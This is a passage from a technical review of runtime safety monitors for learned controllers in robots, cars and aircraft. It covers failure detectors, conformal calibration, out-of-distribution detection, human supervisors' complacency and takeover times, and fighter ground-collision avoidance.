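The researchers tested the detector in simulation and on a real arm, which performed 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They kept three of these tasks out of the detector's training. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On new tasks, the best version averaged 78% in simulation and 64% on the real arm. On tasks the detector had trained on, it reached 87% on the real arm.

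*SAFE* shows detection rates at particular thresholds only as curves, but they can be estimated roughly from the area under the ROC curve. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, and engineers accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs, a detector with an area of 87% catches about 62% of failures. An area of 78% corresponds to about 42% of failures, and 64% to about 22%. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were so varied that their failures had no common pattern.

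The paper measures warning time as a fraction of the run, not in seconds. People watched recordings of the failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in, and the detector often raised its alarm before that point. With one controller in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures after just one time step. The robot had hardly moved, so the detector was presumably picking out difficult tasks or starting positions rather than mistakes. Such an alarm helps if the task can still be cancelled, but is less useful in a car already on the motorway. The failures were also mostly missed grasps and similar mishaps, which are far less serious than driving hazards.

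Tests like this can easily overstate a detector's accuracy. One of the simulators stopped each run as soon as the robot succeeded but let failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would have separated successful runs from failed ones perfectly. The researchers prevented this by comparing all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

The robot detector learns from examples of failure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a monitor for landing aircraft that instead discards any estimate made without the features the network needs.

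### Conformal calibration

Every detector that produces a score needs a threshold. *SAFE* sets it by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of past successful runs. Suppose engineers have nine successful runs and write down the highest score in each:

0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.35, 0.41, 0.58

Engineers set the threshold at 0.58, the highest score among nine successful runs, and the detector raises an alarm only above it. If a tenth successful run comes from the same source as the first nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has a 10% chance of causing a false alarm, whatever the distribution of the scores. Engineers who can accept a 20% chance may lower the threshold to 0.41.

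This calculation does not use failed runs. Suppose the highest scores in five failed runs are 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.70. The threshold of 0.58 catches one of the five, and 0.41 catches three. A detector that produced random scores would meet the same limit on false alarms, but it would flag failed runs no more often than successful ones. The threshold in *SAFE* changes during a run, but its guarantee also limits only alarms on successful runs and does not ensure that the detector catches failures.

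Even the limit on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble those used for calibration. The researchers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones. The false-alarm rate was close to the chosen value on two of the five benchmarks and higher on the other three.

Engineers could instead calibrate on failed runs, which would limit missed failures. With the five failed runs above, an alarm that goes off at any score of 0.30 or more has at most a one in six chance of missing the next failure, but it would also go off in four of the nine successful runs. To guarantee a miss rate of at most one in 1,000, they would need at least 999 recorded failures. Retraining the controller would change how it fails, so they would have to collect the failures again.

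### Uncertainty and disagreement

Other detectors use uncertainty in the controller's output as a warning sign. The simplest works with controllers that assign probabilities to a list of possible movements, and raises an alarm when the probabilities are spread over many of them. Another runs the controller several times on the same image, with some randomness, and measures how much the proposed movements differ. A third compares successive plans, which cover several steps each and overlap. A large change in the overlapping steps suggests that something is wrong.

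*SAFE* tested all three on the same robots as its own detector. It also tested a detector that stores the internal features of past runs and checks whether the current features are closer to those from failures or successes. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for one version of each.

| Warning sign | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
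| Spread of probabilities | 58.0% | 59.2% | 53.5% |
| Differences among ten samples | 70.8% | – | – |
| Changes between successive plans | 73.7% | 45.2% | 38.0% |
| Distance to stored features | 69.6% | 80.4% | 60.3% |
| Score learned from features | 78.0% | 86.8% | 64.2% |

The simulation averages are not strictly comparable, because some methods do not work with every controller. Comparing successive plans worked fairly well in simulation but was worse than guessing on the real arm. This may be because some robots fail by freezing, and a frozen robot's successive plans are similar. Taking ten samples made one controller take 1.5 times as long to choose a movement and another 2.2 times as long, which was too slow for the real arm.

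Uncertainty checks can all miss an error when the network is confident in its wrong answer. If glare completely hides the stopped lorry, the controller may propose the same path every time, as if the road were empty.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An early detector for unfamiliar driving images was SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested on simulated cars. It works as follows:

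1. Engineers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them, on pictures from normal drives. It learns to rebuild familiar scenes well and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.
2. For each picture, they calculate the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
3. They fit a curve called a gamma distribution to the errors from normal drives, and choose a threshold that only a small share of those errors should exceed, such as 5%.
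4. During a drive, the detector averages the error over the last few images and raises an alarm when the average exceeds the threshold.

Three steering networks drove around three tracks, first in their training conditions and then in changing light, rain, snow and fog. A failure meant crashing or leaving the road. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

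With the 5% threshold, the best version flagged 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It also raised false alarms in 4.6% of safe three-second windows in normal conditions, or about one a minute, and in 11.9% of safe windows in altered conditions. A 1% threshold cut the false-alarm rates to 0.2% and 5.2%, but detection fell to 56%. The paper's introduction gives a 77% detection rate with a 1% false-alarm rate, a combination that does not appear in its results.

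Detection was almost as good six seconds before a failure, which surprised Stocco and colleagues. They warn that the test design may explain this. The tracks had a lot of unusual weather and light throughout, so an alarm could come early just because the whole drive looked strange. In the altered conditions, 72% of the alarms were false.

### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that designers build and test out-of-distribution detectors for the wrong task. The designers want to catch a model's errors, but they build and test the detectors to catch unfamiliar inputs. A model can be wrong on a familiar input and right on an unfamiliar one.

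An unfamiliar input can cause no error. Guérin and colleagues brightened a photograph of a cat until it looked very different from the training images, and the network still recognised the cat. Similarly, a controller trained in sunshine may drive well in light rain, in which case a detector that flags the rain causes needless interventions.

A familiar input can also cause an error. The same network labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship, although it had trained on many similar photographs. A driving network might likewise miss a lorry in ordinary daylight, and a detector that flags only unusual images would not catch the error.

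To measure the second problem, the researchers simulated a perfect detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no others. They tested it with two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed objects that the network had no category for, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests. It did worse when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. These networks were image classifiers, so the proportions may differ for a car, but the experiment shows that better detection of unfamiliar images cannot catch every error.

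The choice of target also changed which of six published detectors performed best. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging detectors by the errors they catch. They also suggest defining "normal" with only the training images that the network gets right, whereas engineers usually use all of them. This change raised one detector's average detection rate from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

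Unfamiliarity can still be useful as one of several warning signs. Dario and colleagues combine it with their checks on the operational domain and on the network's own behaviour.

### Checking predicted states against safety rules

A detector can also predict where the vehicle and the objects around it will be, without using the network. It measures their positions and speeds, projects them forward with a model of motion, and raises an alarm if a predicted state breaks a rule, such as a minimum distance. Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor was a simple version of this, but it prevented more than half of the crashes at the last stage of training.

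These detectors do not need examples of failure, and engineers can tell from an alarm which rule is at risk. Their warning time depends on how far ahead they can make useful predictions. Suppose a car in the next lane could accelerate sideways by up to 2 metres per second squared. Its sideways position is then uncertain by 1 metre after one second, 4 after two and 9 after three. A monitor that looks three seconds ahead and allows for every possible movement would need 9 metres of clearance, more than the width of two lanes, and would raise alarms almost constantly in town. If it assumes that other cars stay in their lanes, it will raise fewer false alarms but give little warning when one swerves.

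Signals from outside the network can be very informative. For cars, Advani and colleagues got better predictions from the car's motion and planned path than from the network's internal features, so the success of internal features in robot arms may not carry over.

### Safety gained and hazard remaining

Detection and false-alarm rates treat all errors alike. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that a network may find some pedestrians and miss others, and that missing one on the pavement is less dangerous than missing one on the road. They therefore give each outcome a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures progress on the task. They then compare the average scores of the network alone (f), the network with its monitor (f,m) and a perfect network (f*):

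$$\text{safety gain} = S_{f,m} - S_f$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{f^*} - S_{f,m}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = M_f - M_{f,m}$$

Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones. If an undetected error scores 0 for safety and everything else scores 1, the safety gain is 0.06 and the residual hazard is 0.04. If the mission score drops by 1 for each right answer lost, the availability cost is 0.045. The safety gain and the residual hazard always sum to the hazard of the network alone, here 0.10. The safety gain is 60% of that total, which corresponds to coverage.

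If retraining then reduces the errors to 40 and the monitor catches only 10 of them, coverage drops to 25%. But the residual hazard also falls, from 0.04 to 0.03, so the system is safer. An engineer who tracked only coverage would wrongly conclude that it had become less safe. The safety gain can be negative if interventions such as sudden braking do more harm than good.

In simulation, engineers can estimate these quantities by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends this approach because it tests the monitor as part of the whole system. Guerin and colleagues stress that the results apply only to the network and conditions tested, and that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another network. Popov and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about checkers for ordinary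 software.

### Choosing among several controllers

A monitor usually has one fallback. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, gave theirs 15 learned controllers to choose from, as well as a slow, cautious one for emergencies. The monitor looks at the context, which in the simpler of two driving tasks consists of the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at a junction, and the distance to the car ahead. For each controller c and context ξ, it estimates the probability of breaking a safety rule as

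$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(\theta_c^{T} \xi)$$

θ_c is a list of weights that the monitor learns for each controller, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The monitor selects the controller with the lowest probability. If even that one is above a set limit, the cautious controller takes over.

The researchers learned the weights from 1,000 short simulated drives. For each drive, they picked the combination of controller and context with the most uncertain current estimates. They also proved that, if the formula describes the true probabilities, the gap between the learned monitor and the best possible one of this form shrinks towards zero as the number of drives grows.

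One experiment used 15 controllers, each trained in only one type of condition. When the car followed the average of their commands, it broke the safety rule in more than half of the lane-keeping drives and in almost 90% of drives among other cars and pedestrians. Choosing a controller by context was much safer, even with the cautious controller switched off. With the cautious controller on, and a 30% rate of unnecessary switches to it, up to 80% of the lane-keeping drives and 70% of the others were safe. These results are not good enough for releasing a real car, but they show how much the choice of controller can matter.

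The advantage of choosing over averaging depended on the controllers having different strengths. When all 15 had trained in every condition, averaging gave slightly better lane keeping than choosing, unless the monitor could also use the cautious controller. With 15 controllers instead of one, the monitor still switched unnecessarily to the cautious controller much less often, because it was more likely to have an option with a low estimated risk.

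The monitor in this design prevents some hazards from arising, as better training would, when it picks the network that performs best in rain, and it acts as an ordinary monitor when it switches to the cautious controller. An engineer could therefore account for the same accident rate in two ways, either by treating the 15 networks and the selection rule as a single controller with a lower error rate, or by treating the selection rule as part of a monitor with higher coverage.

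### Detection when the controller improves

Terrosi and colleagues kept their monitor fixed while they trained one controller further, and the monitor's coverage fell. The experiments on failure detectors also include controllers of different quality, but none repeats that test.

The three robot controllers in *SAFE* completed 54%, 60% and 85% of their runs on the same set of simulated tasks. The area under the ROC curve for detecting their failures on new tasks was 73%, 80% and 73%, respectively, so detection did not get steadily worse as the controllers got better. However, the controllers had different designs, and the researchers trained a separate detector for each.

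SelfOracle is closer to a fixed monitor, because it uses only the camera images. In altered conditions, the best of the three steering networks had 121 failures, while the others had 196 and 209. SelfOracle detected 81% of the best network's failures and 76% of each of the others'. But only 20% of its alarms were true with the best network, compared with about 33% and 32% for the others. Detection was no worse with the best network, but each alarm was weaker evidence of danger, as the earlier calculation about rare hazards predicts. These were again three different networks, not one network at different stages of training.

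Luque-Cerpa and colleagues trained a second set of controllers for the harder driving task, using about 150,000 images each instead of 90,000, and then learned a new monitor. More drives were safe, and the monitor made fewer unnecessary switches to the cautious controller. Relearning the monitor after each update may therefore prevent the fall in coverage that Terrosi and colleagues observed. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the researchers did not test the old monitor with the new controllers. Developers would also have to validate the monitor again each time they relearned it.

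### From simulators to real vehicles

Researchers rely on simulators partly because the public driving recordings that Stocco and colleagues considered contained no crashes. A simulator can safely produce hundreds of failures and repeat the same drive with a different detector, so it is useful for exposing weaknesses and showing the trade-off between detecting failures and raising false alarms.

Simulation does not reliably predict how a detector will perform in the real world or how it will rank against others. In the robot experiments, comparing successive plans was among the better methods in simulation but the worst on the real arm. A simulated fallback controller can also be unrealistically good. In Luque-Cerpa and colleagues' experiments, the cautious controller used the simulator's own lane-following routine, which a real car would not have.

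Simulated failures are also far more common than real ones. SelfOracle's test produced 526 failures in 63 two-lap drives. If a real controller created one hazard per 1,000 hours and the detector kept its false-alarm rate of 4.6% per three-second window, the detector would raise about 55 false alarms an hour, or 55,000 for every hazard. A detector for such a car would need a false-alarm rate thousands of times lower. Simulator tests cannot confirm such a rate unless the simulated roads contain the same variety of harmless but unusual scenes as real roads.

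## Studies of people as the monitor

Most cars on sale that can steer themselves use a person as the runtime monitor. In partial automation, the car controls its steering and speed while the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary, so the driver is both the monitor and the fallback. Test drivers in prototype driverless cars and pilots flying on autopilot have a similar job. A person's eyes and understanding of traffic do not depend on the car's perception network, which is an advantage over many of the detectors described above. But people adapt to the controller. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the monitor stayed the same, and coverage fell because training changed the hazards that reached it. With a person, coverage can also fall because the monitor pays less attention.

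### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers in industrial plants automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. The operators' tasks usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and both get harder as the system improves.

One reason is that operators lose skills they do not use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may overshoot too. But operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who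 takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

The other difficulty is that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens, according to the laboratory studies that Bainbridge cites. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, whose operators rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

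In terms of A = h(1 − c), Bainbridge argues that reducing h tends to reduce c. The paper gives reasons to expect this but does not estimate the size of the effect. About 30 years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

### Experiments on complacency

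Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured the effect with a simple flight simulation. In two experiments, 40 people worked through four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers recorded whether people noticed them. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

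After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When people had no other task, they noticed failures very efficiently, and varying the routine's reliability made no difference.

This supports Bainbridge only in part. For some of the people with a constant routine, it was consistently poor, so the main comparison shows an effect of predictability rather than of high reliability. Complacency also seems to depend on having something else to do, so a test driver whose only duty is to watch the road might do better than a commuter with a phone. But a test driver may wait days for a serious failure, while these sessions lasted only half an hour and the routine must have failed fairly often for the researchers to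 compare the groups.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports later experiments with real cars and rarer failures. On a test track, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the driver had to avoid. The researchers had instructed 76 of the drivers about the system's limits or reminded them to supervise it, and 21 of these (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed apparently saw the object but did not realise that they had to act. Coverage for this hazard was therefore at most 72%, even among people who would have passed most attention checks.

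### Attention in partially automated cars

Much of the evidence from ordinary roads comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports a study in which ten people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for a month. By the end of the month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected figures, which IIHS issued after finding errors in the video coding.

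IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a larger study, which followed 29 Volvo drivers for four weeks each. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. A third group, with newer software, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

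The Volvos received an improved lane-centring feature during the study, so comparing the groups might have shown whether a better controller makes drivers less attentive. However, IIHS had also begun to recruit people who drove a lot on highways, so the researchers could not attribute any differences to the software. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* suggests that the third group's distraction may have come from spending so long on roads where the system performs well. That would fit Bainbridge's argument, but the researchers had not expected the result.

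*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study that used eye tracking, also found that people kept their eyes on the road when they drove manually but looked at the in-car display for long periods when the car drove.

### How quickly drivers take over

In conditional automation, drivers may do other things until the car asks them to take over. The car's monitor alerts the driver, who is only the fallback. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

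In the lorry example, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to react would need the alarm at 120 metres to stop in time, and one who takes ten seconds would need it at about 300 metres. Slow drivers matter because takeover times are skewed, with a minority of people taking much longer than average. Individual abilities explain some of the variation. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the main factor in whether people avoided a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

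Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds' notice to take over. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers, and the studies they reviewed recommend 5 to 15 seconds. To give 15 seconds' notice at 25 metres per second, a monitor would have to recognise a hazard 375 metres ahead. Too much notice can also do harm, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes track tests in which two cars gave far too little notice, issuing the takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane.

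Danger can continue after the driver reacts. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They measured time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their current speeds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. A monitor that relies on a human fallback therefore has to allow time for the driver to brake as well as react.

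Wang and Zhou also found signs that drivers catch errors in the car's perception. They reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, of which 323 involved closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the video showed the vehicle, but the car's recorded data omitted it, included it late or did not match the video. The recordings do not show which component was at fault. A Simplex switch that relied on the same data could have missed these hazards, but the drivers took over. The collection cannot show what share of hazards drivers catch, because a hazard that nobody noticed would not have led to a takeover.

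### Whether inattention can cancel a better controller

Suppose a controller creates 10 hazards per million km and an attentive driver averts 90% of them, leaving 1 accident per million km. The table shows how far the share of hazards the driver averts could fall as the controller improves without accidents rising above that rate.

| Hazards per million km | Coverage needed for 1 accident | Accidents if the driver stops watching |
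|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 80% | 5 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

If the driver stops watching altogether, the car has five times as many accidents as before when the controller becomes twice as good, and no more than before when it becomes ten times as good. Inattention can outweigh an improvement in the controller only up to a limit, which is higher when the driver starts out as a better monitor. For a driver with 99% coverage, the controller would have to become a hundred times as good to offset a complete loss of attention.

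*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) describes the same range for test drivers. A prototype that fails every few minutes keeps its driver alert, and one that almost never fails is nearly safe without a driver. In between, failures are common enough to be dangerous but too rare to hold the driver's attention. Koopman and Osyk argue that developers probably need to tighten supervision as a prototype matures through this range, though they may be tempted to relax it. The paper's curves are hypothetical. To measure a real one, researchers would have to observe comparable drivers with controllers of different quality and count the hazards the drivers missed. The road and track studies above instead measured distraction, takeovers or the response to a single staged conflict.

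A rough calculation suggests that ordinary distraction would not cancel out a large improvement in the controller. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) states that looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. If drivers were distracted 30% of the time and their risk doubled during that time, their overall risk would be 1.3 times that of a fully attentive driver. A controller that halved the hazards would more than offset this increase. But supervising drivers may look away for much longer than two seconds, and the calculation leaves out people who watch a hazard without reacting, as happened on the test track.

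IIHS (2024) examined crash records for BMW and Nissan cars and found no clear sign that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what automatic emergency braking and similar features already prevented. Nissans with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centring. But the apparent benefit was the same on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on, so something else about the cars or their drivers probably explains it, perhaps better headlights. Driver inattention may have cancelled a real benefit from steadier driving, or the system may have had little effect. The records do not show whether the system was on when a crash happened, and the cars were between five and eleven years old.

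### Reminders, attention monitoring and training

Bainbridge suggested that operators might need "alarms on alarms", and carmakers have added driver monitors. The other half of the 2024 IIHS research tested the monitor in a Tesla Model 3. At the time, the car measured attention only by whether the driver was applying a turning force to the steering wheel. If the driver wasn't, the car showed a reminder, then gave a series of stronger alerts, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the driver-assistance system for the rest of the trip.

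Fourteen people new to partial automation drove about 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of escalations fell by 64% as drivers learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated. In the seconds around each reminder, they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. IIHS concluded that escalating alerts are very effective at changing behaviour but do not necessarily make drivers more attentive. Fewer alarms are weak evidence of safety here, as they are when a controller has been retrained on its monitor's alarms.

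A camera that follows the driver's head and eyes is harder to fool with a nudge of the steering wheel. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, engineers tested such systems by covering the camera, obscuring the driver's face and having the driver look down. No car's safeguards did well in every category, but at least one car did well in each. Better cameras would help with drivers who look away, but they would not have helped the 21 people on the test track who were looking at the object they hit.

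Training has to correct what drivers expect, and telling people about a system's limits did not prevent those crashes. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, through a short period of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Parasuraman and colleagues' results might suggest deliberately varying how well the automation performs, but Bainbridge warned that operators will not trust a system that is made to fail more often.

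Designers can also give the driver more to do. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners of such cars were 40 to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, and having hands on the wheel did not prevent the test-track crashes.

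### Taking the person out of the immediate loop

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response essential, and argued against building the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The lorry hazard is of this kind, because its 1.9-second warning is too short for the average driver in takeover experiments.

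Driverless taxis apply this to the whole journey. They have to reach a safe state without a driver, although remote staff can assist them. IIHS reports that Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers do. Improving the controller can't make a driver less attentive, because there is no driver. But the controller and its automatic monitor must also handle the hazards that an alert driver would have caught, including objects missing from the car's data.

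De Winter, of Delft University of Technology, has studied the opposite arrangement, in which the person drives and the automation is the backup. An eye tracker detects when the driver is distracted, and the computer takes control only if needed. The driver stays in practice and always has something to do, which avoids Bainbridge's main problems. Drivers could still come to rely on the backup, so the design does not indicate whether the backup is active. Drivers also lose the convenience of letting the car do most of the driving.

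## Runtime monitoring in aviation and its service record

The arrangement de Winter studied, with a person in control and a computer as the backup, has protected American fighter pilots since 2014. Airliners have carried automatic monitors for much longer. Nearly all of these systems monitor human pilots or conventional software, so their record is better evidence about monitors than about learned controllers.

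### Monitors on airliners

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the rudder, elevators and other control surfaces. On Airbus airliners, each of these computers has two channels. The command channel calculates how far a surface should move and sends the order. The monitor channel makes the same calculation separately and compares the results. If they differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and another one takes over. The set amount has to allow for small differences in timing and sensor readings between the channels, or the computers would keep disconnecting when nothing was wrong.

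Both channels are conventional software. The comparison catches broken electronics, and it catches programming errors if different programmers wrote the two channels. It does not catch a mistake in a specification that both channels follow, because both give the same wrong answer. The method also works poorly for learned controllers, since two networks trained for the same task can give different answers that are both acceptable.

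Envelope protection limits what the aircraft can do, whoever commands it. In the normal mode of an Airbus A320, holding the stick fully to one side cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, and pulling it fully back cannot stall it. Envelope protection is also conventional software, and it acts on the measured state of the aircraft, so a faulty sensor can trigger it needlessly. Such false activations have contributed to several serious incidents.

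Both controllers on the Boeing 777, mentioned earlier as Sha's example of Simplex in use, are also conventional. The secondary controller, which backs up the main one, uses the control laws of the 747, as Jackson and colleagues note. The 747 had been in airline service for 25 years when the 777 entered service in 1995. Boeing therefore had a long service record for the older laws, although on a different aircraft, and a newly trained network has no comparable record.

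Airliners carry a system called TCAS to help avoid collisions with other aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such systems warn the pilots and recommend a manoeuvre, which the pilots then have to fly. TCAS is a conventional system, whereas the ACAS Xu networks discussed earlier were trained on a table of advice.

### How fighters avoid the ground

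Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. Hard turns can drain the blood from a pilot's brain and cause a blackout, and a busy or disoriented pilot may not notice a descent. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), works as follows:

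1. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position, altitude and known performance.
2. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, which it carries on board.
3. As long as a recovery would still clear the ground, it leaves the pilot alone. When a crash becomes likely, it prompts the pilot to pull up.
4. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control at the last moment, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
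5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it hands back control. The pilot can also override it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* classifies Auto GCAS as an "implicit" Simplex design. Like Simplex, it switches control fully, in this case from the pilot to a recovery manoeuvre. It is implicit because it calculates during the flight whether a recovery is still possible, rather than using a recovery region that engineers calculated in advance.

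A simplified calculation shows how late the recovery can begin. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If it needs one second to roll upright, it loses 100 metres before it starts to pull up. During a 5 g pull-up, gravity cancels about 1 g, leaving about 39 metres per second squared to bend the path upwards. The jet then follows a circle with a radius of about 200²/39, or 1,020 metres, and loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or 140 metres, before it is level. The recovery must therefore begin about 240 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. In a 60-degree dive, the figure is about 680 metres.

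If the fallback were a pilot who needed two seconds to react, the alarm in the 30-degree dive would have to come at 440 metres instead of 240. Pilots who dive towards a target and pull out in good time would get many more false alarms. With an automatic fallback, the monitor can wait until a competent, conscious pilot would almost certainly have acted.

The designers also ranked the system's requirements in an unusual order, with preventing crashes last. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists them as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The system must never exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. It must also let pilots fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation. If the requirements conflict, the designers would rather the system fail to prevent a crash than intervene harmfully or needlessly. In the earlier equation with false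 alarms, they first made f and k small, then raised coverage as far as those limits allowed.

### Counting the saves

As of December 2026, the count since late 2014 stands at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. Lockheed Martin's page gives these numbers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli branch, repeated them at a conference as minimum figures. The count was four saves when Airman Magazine's article appeared, and AFRL put it at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a save in July 2020.

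Counting an event as a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. Airman Magazine describes a case in which a student blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and the jet fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet. The instructor, watching from another jet, saw the student's jet pull up but could not tell whether the student or the system had done it. They found out after the flight from a recording of the student's cockpit display.

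Two other saves were harder to attribute to the system because the pilots woke up during the recovery and helped to pull up. Futurism reports that the Air Force Safety Center credited the system because the pilots would have acted too late on their own. Judging whether the system prevented a crash is easier here than with automatic braking in a car, because investigators can use the recorded flight path and the laws of motion to calculate where the aircraft would have gone if the pilot had stayed unconscious.

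Other successful interventions are harder to credit with preventing an accident. AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, describes the first emergency use of Garmin's automatic landing system for civil aircraft. The system engaged on a twin-engine turboprop after the cabin lost pressure, and it landed the aircraft near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they let the system finish the flight because of cloud, mountains and ice. They might have landed safely without it.

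The system's coverage depends on both the crashes it prevented and those it failed to prevent, so it cannot be calculated from the number of saves alone. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. Service experience is too limited to confirm this figure. Even if the system had met only 12 hazards and averted all of them, this would show with 95% confidence only that its coverage is at least 78%.

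Flight tests provide more trials. By late 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. By the rule of three, the recovery fails at most about once in 560 attempts under those test conditions. But test pilots chose the dives, and real emergencies may include situations they did not anticipate.

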